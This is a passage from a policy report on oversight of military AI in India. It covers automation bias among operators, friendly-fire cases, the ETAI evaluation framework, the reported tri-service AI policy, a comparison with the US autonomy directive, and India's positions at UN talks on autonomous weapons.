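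The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, in 8.5 per cent of rounds compared with 4.6 per cent when it had not. Testing made almost no difference among the public, who changed their answers in 11.7 per cent of rounds with it and 11.4 per cent without.

The study cannot establish that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it in 2025. The test also differed from real military decisions in that no one's life depended on the answers.

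Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure looks inflated. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four ninths of them, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept the same answer after receiving matching advice would then count as having rejected it.

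### The Indian brief on missile defence

Shaw's CENJOWS brief of May 2026 applies this research to India's forces. Its central example is a hypothetical S-400 air-defence crew during a crisis with Pakistan. The computer labels an approaching object a cruise missile, and the operator has nine seconds to authorise a shot, which is too little time to check with civilian air traffic control. The operator fears letting a missile through more than hitting the wrong target, so fires and shoots down a civilian drone or a friendly fighter with a faulty transponder.

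Shaw made up this scenario, so it does not show how often Indian crews defer to the S-400. The brief's other scenarios, such as a border robot that mistakes wild sheep in fog for crouching men, do not show this either. The scenarios are useful as designs for exercises, because each specifies what the machine gets wrong and what the operator can see.

The real cases in the brief are better evidence, but its account of the Patriots is unreliable. According to one passage, the system mistook both friendly jets for anti-radiation missiles, and according to another, it mistook them for ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board lists one misidentification of each kind. Shaw also describes an operator who watched the system engage and did nothing, whereas Central Command found that the crew that fired on the Tornado believed it was acting in self-defence. A stop button might help an operator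 who freezes, but a crew that believes it is under attack needs better information.

In the brief, Shaw cites studies in which Indian soldiers' thinking and vigilance declined at high altitude, and infers that crews in the Himalayas will trust machines more. This is plausible, but tired people might also ignore a machine or fail to notice its warnings. The army could find out by giving Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test to the same soldiers at sea level and at 15,000 feet.

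### What makes oversight work

People need time to decide, but more time alone would not have prevented these accidents. The Tornado's attackers had about a minute and the officers at Srinagar had four. Both had far longer than Shaw's nine seconds, or the 1.8 seconds per drone that a lone officer approving every shot might have in a mass raid on the Akashteer network. The extra time helped little because the people deciding did not have, or did not seek, another source of information.

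The value of independent information can be put in a simple formula:

chance of shooting a friendly aircraft = chance that the machine mislabels it × chance that the operator approves the mistake

If the machine mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 and the operator catches nine mistakes in ten, the risk of an uncaught mistake is one in 10,000. But an operator who sees only the machine's icon has little reason to doubt it. If that operator approves nine mistakes in ten, the risk is nine in 10,000, almost as high as with no operator.

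Shaw proposes requiring operators to look for one piece of evidence against the machine's conclusion before a high-stakes engagement. At Srinagar, that could have meant asking the tower whether any helicopters were due. An isolated Patriot battery might have had nobody to ask, so the rule would have needed better communications to work there.

Shaw also wants systems to give reasons for their outputs, for example by listing the speed, height and missing IFF reply that led to a "hostile" label. This would help an officer who knew that Srinagar's helicopters flew with IFF off. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Prompts to check the answer independently worked better.

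Training has to include system failures, because operators rarely see good systems fail. An operator who handles 20 alerts a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 alerts will see a mistake about once every 50 days. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Shaw suggests simulators in which the AI sometimes gives false information, with marks for catching it. Instructors would also have to mark down trainees who reject good advice, because otherwise the quickest way to pass would be to distrust everything.

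Operators also need to know the system's error rate in conditions like those they face. Patriot would have done very well in tests against waves of missiles, but those tests would have shown little about its safety when many friendly jets were flying. In the 2003 war, it would have been useful to know what share of missile warnings were caused by friendly aircraft. The cadets' results suggest that at least some users adjust their trust when they learn how well tested a system is.

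None of this helps if an officer who has doubts is afraid to act on them. Shaw argues that Indian officers have an incentive to follow the machine. If they override it and the mission fails, superiors can accuse them of ignoring intelligence, but if they follow it into a disaster, they can say they followed its advice. Shaw recommends legal protection for commanders who override an AI on reasonable grounds. That protection should extend to junior crew members who halt a launch for safety reasons, since the inquiry found that the BrahMos crew had failed to intervene.

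### When people cost more than they save

People are slow and make mistakes of their own, as Budgam and the BrahMos launch show. Whether requiring their approval does more good than harm depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles are in the sky. Suppose a machine mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, and an operator catches three quarters of those mistakes but also wrongly refuses to fire at one real missile in ten. The table compares the traffic over Iraq in 2003 with a hypothetical mass attack.

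| | Iraq, 2003 | Mass missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | 400 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 900 |
| Friendly aircraft the operator saves | about 3 | 0.03 |
| Missiles the operator wrongly lets through | about 1 | 90 |

In Iraq, the operator saves three aircraft for each missile they let through. In the mass attack, requiring the operator's approval would be disastrous even if it took no time. The approval rule therefore has to change with what is in the air.

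Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would not remove the risk to aircraft, because the Patriot system misclassified one of the friendly jets as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, but still recommended more human control over major actions. It also recommended giving friendly aircraft safe corridors home, which could reduce the danger.

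Human error is also a reason to use software to check people's decisions. At Srinagar, a software lock could have blocked the missile unless the command network had marked the target as hostile or a second officer had spoken to the tower and agreed to fire. Such a lock would delay a shot at a real enemy drone that the network had missed. At Srinagar, the four minutes between the order and the hit were probably enough for the second officer to speak to the tower.

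## India's written safeguards: the 2024 evaluation framework and the 2026 AI policy

A call to the control tower would probably have saved the helicopter at Budgam, but people take such precautions reliably only if someone has a duty to require them. Two Indian documents could create that duty for AI. The Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework of October 2024 is for judging whether an AI system is good enough to use. An AI policy for all three services, which became known in March 2026, covers what the forces may use AI for, including autonomous weapons.

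### What the ETAI framework contains

General Chauhan, then CDS, and the chairman of DRDO launched the ETAI framework on 17 October 2024. DRDO's Scientific Analysis Group, a laboratory that specialises in cryptography, developed the framework. According to the official release, which DRDO (2024) republished, it has five broad principles and a set of criteria for judging whether a system meets them. Separate ETAI Guidelines list measures for each stage of the "AI pipeline", from collecting data to operating the finished program. Developers would apply the measures as they build a system, and evaluators would check the result against the criteria.

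Suma Varughese, a DRDO director general, called the framework "risk-based", which normally means programs that could cause deaths face stricter checks than programs that order supplies.

The release names the five principles but does not define them or list the criteria. The table gives the usual engineering meaning of each principle and applies it to a program that looks for tanks in pictures from a drone.

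| Principle | Usual meaning | Question about the tank program |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | The system performs consistently, even in difficult conditions | Does it still recognise a tank under a camouflage net? |
| Safety and security | Its failures do not cause unacceptable harm, and outsiders cannot tamper with it | What happens if the camera fails, or if an enemy alters the training pictures? |
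| Transparency | People can find out how it works and why it gave a particular result | Can an investigator tell which version labelled a bus as a tank? |
| Fairness | It does not make many more mistakes about some groups than about others | Does it mistake one region's lorries for tanks more often than another's? |
| Privacy | It protects personal data | How long do the forces keep footage of villagers? |

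The European Defence Agency defines robustness as keeping up the intended performance "under any circumstances". No tank program can do that, because an ordinary camera can't see through thick enough fog. Even with a careful definition like this one, the evaluator has to decide which circumstances count.

The five principles do not include human control, so a weapon could satisfy all of them and still choose and attack targets by itself. The unpublished criteria may deal with this under safety, but General Subramani asked for both safeguards and human involvement, and the principles alone cover only the safeguards. They also omit accountability, which the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog includes among seven principles for AI, according to the law firm JSA.

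### Who checks, and whether anyone has to

The release describes ETAI as "a structured approach" for developers and evaluators. It mentions no duty to use the framework, no penalty for ignoring it and no officer with the power to stop a system that fails. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, concluded that India's military AI still lacks "explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and relies on organisations' internal practices. The ministry could bind a supplier to ETAI by contract, but there is no public record of how often it does so.

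Varughese said that DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework. DRDO has the specialists to do this, but it would often be evaluating its own systems. Another of its directors general, Chandrika Kaushik, said in February 2026 that DRDO had started to include AI in almost everything it develops, wherever there is data to analyse (Asianet Newsable). An evaluator who fails a colleague's program may delay a project that matters to both of them. This conflict is less of a problem when DRDO assesses a private company's product.

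Kaushik also mentioned a second set of DRDO guidelines, for verifying and validating AI. Verification checks whether a program meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does the job its users need. A program that finds 95 per cent of tanks in clear daytime pictures, as its specification required, could pass verification but fail validation because the unit that ordered it fights mostly at night.

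Britain has made it easier to find out who is responsible. UK Defence Journal reported that each major organisation within the country's defence ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI. These officers work for the organisations they oversee, so they are not fully independent, but the ministry publishes a report on their work that Parliament and the press can question.

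India does not appear to have published any ETAI assessment results, even for a harmless system such as a maintenance forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether any system has failed an assessment. In October 2026 an Indian member of parliament told the United Nations that India "has developed" the framework (Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*), which is true but doesn't show how many systems have been assessed under it.

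### Testing a program that recognises tanks

The army already has a weapon that needs this kind of program. According to Joshi, it acquired its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023, and the swarm can reportedly strike at least 50 kilometres into enemy territory and home in on moving armoured columns. Suppose a company offers new recognition software for such a swarm, and an evaluator wants to apply ETAI to that software.

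The evaluator first needs pictures the developer has never seen. They should cover places where the army might fight, such as the Rajasthan desert, the fields of Punjab and the mountains of Ladakh, by day and by night. Many should show things that are not enemy tanks, including tractors, buses, burning tanks and India's own armour. India's T-90s and Pakistan's T-80UDs both come from Soviet designs, so a program might confuse them in pictures taken from above.

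DRDO has funded tools for some of this work. A company in Pune developed them with guidance from DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, and they include modules for assessing data, "AI believability" and active learning (DRDO's *Development of Tools for Data Assessment, Active Learning & Believability*). In active learning, the program selects the pictures its output is least certain for, and people label them and add them to its training data. This is an efficient way to improve a program, but the evaluator must keep those pictures out of the test, or the program's score will include pictures it was trained on.

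The number of pictures depends on the error rate the army will accept. If a program makes no mistakes at all in a test, a standard approximation gives the size of test needed to be 95 per cent confident in it:

pictures needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

To show that the program mistakes fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, the evaluator has to test it on about 3,000 pictures of civilian vehicles and find no mistakes. Doing this for six conditions (three kinds of terrain, each by day and by night) takes about 18,000 pictures. The pictures also have to be independent, because 3,000 frames from one video of one bus provide little more evidence than a single picture.

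Pooling the test conditions can save money, but an average can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a program misidentifies nine of 9,000 daytime pictures and 100 of 1,000 night pictures. Its overall error rate is about 1 per cent, but its error rate at night is 10 per cent.

The evaluator would then try to fool the program with decoys, smoke, nets and painted patterns. The European Defence Agency suggests introducing errors and simulating attacks to measure robustness. People who did not build the program should design these attacks, since developers tend to defend against the tricks they have already thought of.

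No published ETAI threshold specifies which failure would block deployment. A sensible threshold would be much stricter about false alarms, which can kill civilians, than about missed tanks.

The threshold should also depend on whether an officer reviews each picture before the drones attack. A test result might be good enough to approve the program only if an officer does that review.

It is unclear who would sign the approval. In an ordinary purchase, the army lists what the equipment must do in a document called the General Staff Qualitative Requirements, companies bid, and technical evaluation and trials follow. CENJOWS (2026) described a workshop that took suppliers and officers through these steps. India's rules for defence purchases also have a chapter on software, which according to Gowri covers projects whose main product is the output of an AI. That would include a recognition program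 sold separately, but might not include the same program inside an attack drone, because the main product would then be the drone.

Evaluation has to continue after a system is approved and bought, because the enemy will change its camouflage. Gowri recommends repeated assessment after deployment and cites a proposal from the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, for the forces to keep updating the system's data with situations it had missed. But each round of retraining changes the program slightly, and learning to recognise a new camouflage net may cause it to start mistaking haystacks for tanks. The evaluator would have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones.

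### What "meaningful human oversight" could require

The ETAI framework can help establish how often the tank program is wrong. The second document, the tri-service AI policy that HQ IDS drew up, should settle whether the program's answer may trigger an attack. Manu Pubby reported in The Economic Times on 17 March 2026 that the policy embraces lethal autonomous weapons and drone swarms while keeping "meaningful human oversight". The forces do not appear to have published the policy or a definition of that phrase.

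The two halves of the reported policy put some limits on what the phrase can mean. By definition, an autonomous weapon attacks without a person approving every target, so oversight has to come either before launch, when a commander sets the area, the time and the kind of target, or afterwards, from someone who watches and can stop the attack. If the report is accurate, the policy accepts weapons with no human in the loop, at least in some circumstances.

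That would go further than some Indian officers want. Shivane (2026), a retired lieutenant general, argued in January, two months before the report, that the focus must be on "Human in the Loop" and that AI should give an operational advantage without taking over control. Shivane's reason was that autonomy without oversight had already led to attacks on friendly forces and civilian property.

Gowri defends a gradual approach to the policy's goal. People would at first take part in every decision, then supervise, and finally let the system run with minimal intervention once they had enough confidence in it. This is reasonable for sorting documents, but Gowri's source for the three stages is an article about managing business data, where someone can usually correct a wrong entry the next day. Confidence in weapons is also harder to establish, because years of successful exercises would reveal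 little about how the tank program behaves when a real enemy is trying to deceive it.

A measurable definition of "meaningful" might require that the person have a minimum time for each decision, a source of information other than the program, and a working way to stop the attack. Maven, an American system that proposes targets, generates 3,000 options a day, according to CAPSS's *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. A minimum of 20 minutes for each would require 42 people on duty at all times.

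Without such a definition, a commander and an inspector could both cite the policy and still disagree about the same swarm. The commander might point out that an officer chose the valley and the half-hour in which the drones could attack, and the inspector might reply that nobody looked at the vehicles there.

It is also unclear how far a joint staff policy binds the services, which operate the weapons. It could be an order, a condition for joint purchases or only advice, depending on who issued it and in what form.

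### How the American directive compares

The US Department of Defense has had a directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) since 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The table compares the main clauses of the 2023 text with what is public about the Indian documents.

| Subject | US directive (2023) | Indian documents |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three again before the forces field them | No official named as responsible for approval |
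| Testing | Realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts | ETAI criteria and measures, without published pass marks |
| Changes | New tests after changes to the system, including changes from machine learning | Gowri's proposal for repeated assessment, but no published requirement |
| Human judgement | The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Meaningful human oversight", without a published definition |
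| Limits | A weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator | No published rule |
| Exceptions | The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent need | No published procedure |

The biggest difference is in the review. Under the American rules, the review of the tank program would depend on who picks the target. If an operator selects each tank and the drone only steers towards it, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs testing but not the special review. If the drones pick the tanks themselves, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the project before formal development begins. If a company or a military unit uses a software update to turn the first kind of weapon into the second, the old approval no longer applies.

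The clause on limits would also settle part of what India has left open about drones that lose their radio link. A munition that could no longer tell whether it was inside its approved area would have to break off or contact an operator, and without a link it could only break off.

The directive is hardly more precise about human judgement than the Indian policy. It does not require a human in the loop, and the American government has explained that "appropriate" levels of judgement can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander's decision about where and when to release the swarm might be enough to comply. The directive also sets no maximum error rate.

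The directive also has gaps in its coverage. Weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden or mass attacks are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles. That exemption makes sense because these weapons, like Akashteer, have to respond quickly. The directive also leaves out software that is not part of a weapon, such as a program that only recommends targets. This exclusion is harder to justify, because a hurried officer may approve almost everything the program recommends. ETAI is broader and applies to AI in general, so on paper it covers both the recommendation program and the drone.

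India could copy the American review without its vague wording. It would need to name the officials who sign off on a weapon and define which changes to the weapon require their approval again.

### Guidelines or binding rules

India has so far preferred flexibility in governing both civilian and military AI. The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rely on voluntary measures, with an AI Safety Institute to provide technical validation. On weapons, MP-IDSA's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* describes India as championing "flexible, voluntary commitments" that preserve human accountability and respect for the laws of war.

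The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows yet which tests will matter most. A rule written in 2022 might have specified in detail how to test an image classifier but not covered a language model that drafts attack plans. Developers can also learn to pass the tests on a fixed checklist and neglect everything else. *Certification of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* finds that regulators around the world are moving from compliance alone towards asking for evidence that a system is safe.

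This argument supports flexibility in how systems are tested, but it doesn't justify skipping tests. Aviation regulators who ask for evidence can still refuse a certificate. Under a voluntary framework, a project office running six months late could drop the night trials without having to tell anyone outside the office. Gowri makes a similar point about India, where organisations face no consequences for failing to comply.

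An opinion article in Firstpost warns that safeguards erode "in procurement language" as "human in the loop" becomes "human on the loop" and emergency exceptions become routine. It calls for measurable thresholds in directives and contracts, and for logs that let investigators trace each step of an attack. The warning applies especially to weapons with adjustable modes, because changing one line in a requirement can remove the officer's approval without an announced change of policy.

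The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Bharat for AI Enabling Frameworks for Trust* (2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme, a defence benchmark that would measure compliance with the laws of war and Indian law as well as accuracy and bias. Parts of this would work for the tank program. An evaluator can count how often the program confuses civilian vehicles with tanks, which bears directly on the legal duty to distinguish between them. But the law also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether an attack is excessive depends on who is near the tank and how much destroying it matters that day, so no one can judge that in advance by scoring the program.

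JSA reports that experts want a separate Defence AI Regulatory Authority. Its advantage over the present arrangement is that it could refuse a DRDO product without harming its own projects. It would need engineers with security clearances, however, and Gowri notes that India is short of skilled people for military AI. If it had a dozen specialists and hundreds of systems to assess, it would either delay them all or approve most of them on paperwork alone.

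A narrower binding rule looks more practical. The ministry could let evaluators choose the tests but refuse to field any AI that can select or recommend targets until a named officer outside the project has signed the ETAI assessment. The officer would sign again after each update that affects targeting. Software for stock ledgers and transcription could stay under the voluntary guidelines, which would free the scarce specialists to assess targeting systems.

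In a war, the forces would sometimes need to field a program before its tests were complete. A binding rule can allow for that with a written waiver that names the person who granted it, lists the missing tests and expires after, say, 60 days. Under guidelines alone, an officer can skip those tests without a waiver, and investigators may find no record after an accident that anyone decided to take the risk.

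## India at the United Nations: responsible use, but no new treaty?

A rule made by India's defence ministry would bind only India's forces. Since 2013, governments have also discussed international rules for autonomous weapons, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty's protocols ban or limit particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 the Convention's members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons, according to MP-IDSA. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, was the group's first chair.

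On 21 October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, spoke for India in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Sehrawat said India had a domestic framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence (ETAI) and had co-sponsored the first UN informal exchanges on military AI, in Geneva that June. The rest of the speech, as IANS reported it, was mostly about mines, homemade bombs and help for their victims.

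The June exchanges were broader than the expert group's talks on weapons, covering military AI in general and its effects on international peace and security. The UN's disarmament office convened them with the Netherlands and South Korea, according to NDTV. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and that human judgement and oversight must continue "throughout the AI lifecycle". Singh also spoke about developing countries' access to AI, the disagreement over which forum should set the rules, and the danger of armed groups obtaining advanced AI. The exchanges let governments compare views but did not commit them to anything.

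### From voting against to voting in favour

India's votes on autonomous weapons have changed a good deal since 2023. The table shows the vote totals in the First Committee, where all UN members can vote on a resolution before it goes to the full General Assembly.

| Year | For | Against | Abstentions | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
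| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | For |

A UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. India's vote that year is unconfirmed.

The change does not mean that India now wants a treaty. Explaining its vote in November 2025, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the Convention was the right forum. The sponsors had conceded at least as much as India had. India also abstained on a paragraph about human rights law, which it considered outside the committee's subject. Human rights law matters for autonomous weapons because it also applies outside war, for example to their use by police and border guards.

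India has kept more distance from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which governments organise outside the UN. It did not endorse the call to action from The Hague in 2023 or the blueprint from Seoul in 2024. Neither was legally binding, so a dislike of binding rules cannot fully explain India's decision. Another reason may be concern about competing rulebooks, which Singh warned of in a speech in June. Singh wanted initiatives by smaller groups of countries to support the established UN talks, not replace them.

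### Which weapons India would regulate

Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, said India could support a "politically binding instrument", a formal promise without the force of law. The instrument would build on 11 principles that the expert group had already agreed, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons.

However, India would apply new rules to very few weapons. According to India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon only if it identifies, selects and engages a target with no human in or on the loop for any of the three steps. The table applies this test to air-defence batteries and loitering munitions.

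| Weapon | What a person does | Would India's test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery that waits for approval | Approves each shot | No |
| Battery that fires by itself at 100 drones | Watches and can press stop | No |
| Munition that follows a lorry after jamming | Marked the lorry beforehand | No |
| Munition that attacks any army lorry after jamming | Set the area, time and type of target | Probably |

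The second row shows the main weakness of the test. A supervisor with under two seconds for each drone can hardly stop a mistake, but their presence would exempt the battery from the rules. A manufacturer could add a stop button to almost any weapon and get the same exemption.

India supports a ban on using a weapon, even a fully autonomous one, only if forces cannot use it in compliance with the law of war. Such use is already illegal, so this ban would add little. It might still help if states had to show before buying a weapon that they could use it lawfully, but India wants the rules to cover only use, not development.

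India also proposed softer wording for many of the safeguards. States would be "encouraged to" reduce risks, where the draft said they "should". They would limit a weapon's targets, area and operating time only "where appropriate and feasible". Limits on area and time are among the few protections that still work after a munition loses its radio link, and India's wording would let a commander drop them if he or she judged them unfeasible.

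### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Treaty supporters use "meaningful human control" to mean that the person using a weapon understands how it behaves, knows enough about the target and its surroundings, and can limit or stop the attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly accountable for an attack without such control. For example, it would be hard to blame an officer for a strike on a bus if the officer could not have known that the weapon confused buses with tanks.

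Governments broadly agree that such control is important but disagree on what it means, according to Takshashila Institution's *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms* (2025). In March 2025 India asked the expert group to delete "human control" throughout the draft and keep only "human judgement". It argued that software can also exercise control, whereas judgement requires human thought. Software can indeed exercise control, as an autopilot does over an aircraft, but the word "human" in "human control" already excludes it.

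A commander can exercise "judgement" before launch and then have no further influence on the weapon, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens.

Six months later, the draft combined the two terms as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India (2025) explicitly told the group that this should not require continuous human involvement, and that earlier decisions "at design, programming, and mission-planning stages" should be able to satisfy it.

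India has a point about continuous involvement. Armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall after launch, and a rule requiring a person to steer every weapon until impact would ban many of them. But a decision made the day before an attack differs greatly from one made two minutes before. A programmer who puts "army lorry" on a target list cannot know that a bus will stop beside one three years later. Approvals that expire would account for that difference while still allowing advance decisions.

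The expert group agreed on a text in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records how delegations interpreted it. The text requires control and human judgement, which, according to Italy, people may exercise "directly or indirectly". That is compatible with India's view that decisions before launch can be enough. Mexico wanted a clearer definition, and Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability.

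India called the result a strong and carefully balanced foundation. By Brazil's account, however, the text had lost reliability as a safeguard, which is one of the principles of India's own ETAI framework.

### India's reasons, and the replies

India argues that the existing law of war covers all weapons, including future ones. The law's duties to protect civilians apply whether a soldier or a program picks the target. Ray added that new technology could improve compliance. This is plausible, since a munition that can recognise an ambulance and turn away is better than a shell that cannot.

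The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, replies that the law places these duties on people. A commander who does not know what a weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, cannot judge whether the strike is lawful. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the call for a binding treaty in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

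Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants similar bans. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not cover Ray's accurate munition, but a ban on targeting people would if the munition attacked soldiers, however rarely it made mistakes. So better accuracy could settle the argument over the first ban but not the second, which also rests on the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill.

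India's record on mines weakens its legal argument against a new treaty. The duty to distinguish civilians from fighters applied to mines long before the Convention's members wrote special rules for them, and India accepted those rules. In the October speech, Sehrawat said India had met its obligations under them, including the ban on producing undetectable mines. India opposes this kind of limit on production for autonomous weapons. Its diplomats acknowledge that treaties can create such limits, so existing law is not a reason to reject a new treaty.

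India's argument about the forum is stronger. The Convention includes the major military powers, and India (2024) said it strikes a "fine balance" between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a wider concern that parallel talks could split the debate and make agreement harder. Singapore said at the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out. A ban without China, Pakistan or India would do little to protect people near India's borders.

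But the Convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block what the other 127 want. Austria argued in September that another round of discussion would resolve nothing and members should negotiate. Treaty supporters can also point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the Convention after its members failed to produce one. India, the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but more than 160 countries did.

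India also says that countries live in "differing security realities", but doesn't specify its own. It may have its long borders in mind, since it referred to the defence needs of states with such borders when explaining why it abstained on a mine-ban resolution in 2025. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, where drones that keep working under jamming would be useful. A treaty would also limit its neighbours' drones if they joined and complied, but compliance would be difficult to check because a software update can turn a munition that waits for approval into one that does not.

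India's last main reason is access to technology. It wants to avoid "stigmatising" AI, which it hopes will reduce poverty, and Singh asked for "equitable access" for developing countries. The worry makes sense for rules on components, because the same camera and chip can be used to find a tank or inspect crops. It is much less convincing as an objection to a rule on what a weapon may attack, because such a rule would not affect a farmer's drone.

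### What the November conference decided

On 16 November 2026, the Convention's members began meeting in Geneva to decide what to do with the expert group's text. According to Edwards, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, and the campaign's director estimated that about a dozen opposed it, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, but Russia rejected the word "negotiate". By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the members had replaced it with "elaborate", dropped a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and left open whether the resulting "instrument" would be binding. Løvold supports a treaty and calls the outcome a setback, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks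 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes a watered-down agreement. The New Indian Express headline, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), is more hopeful, and a binding protocol remains possible.

Løvold does not mention India, and what India's delegation said in the closed meetings is not public. The result is close to what India asked for in September: time to "continue deliberations", decisions by consensus and no parallel talks. It goes a little further, because the members now have to produce an instrument, not just discuss one.

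India's record therefore shows support for the principle of responsible use and for a voluntary agreement. India resists a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for now, but has not ruled one out for good. It does not object to arms treaties in general. In February, India (2026) backed negotiations on a legally binding agreement to prevent an arms race in outer space, and said that voluntary measures there could not substitute for one. It has not explained why voluntary measures would be enough for autonomous weapons.

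### Does this fit the general's call?

General Subramani's call for human involvement is compatible with India's position in Geneva, mainly because both are so broad. He may have meant that someone must decide where, when and against what a weapon may be used, and India's diplomats agree with that. But if he meant that an officer must approve each strike, he disagrees with the diplomats, who have spent years keeping open the option of strikes without such approval. The reported tri-service policy accepts autonomous weapons under "meaningful human oversight", which suggests that the forces want that option too.

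A government can reasonably impose a stricter rule on itself than it accepts in a treaty, because it can relax its own rule in an emergency and does not have to trust its neighbours to follow the same one. But this argument supports India's position only if India has a stricter rule, and it has not published one for conventional weapons. It has been clearer about nuclear weapons, telling the Conference on Disarmament in February that humans would make any decision to use them.

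In September, India proposed that the expert group become a place where governments discuss how they apply the agreed principles at home. This offers a way to close the gap, but to take part convincingly, India would have to bring more than the names of ETAI's five principles. Without needing a treaty or Russia's consent, it could present one completed assessment, with the secret details removed, or its rule for a munition that loses contact with its operator.
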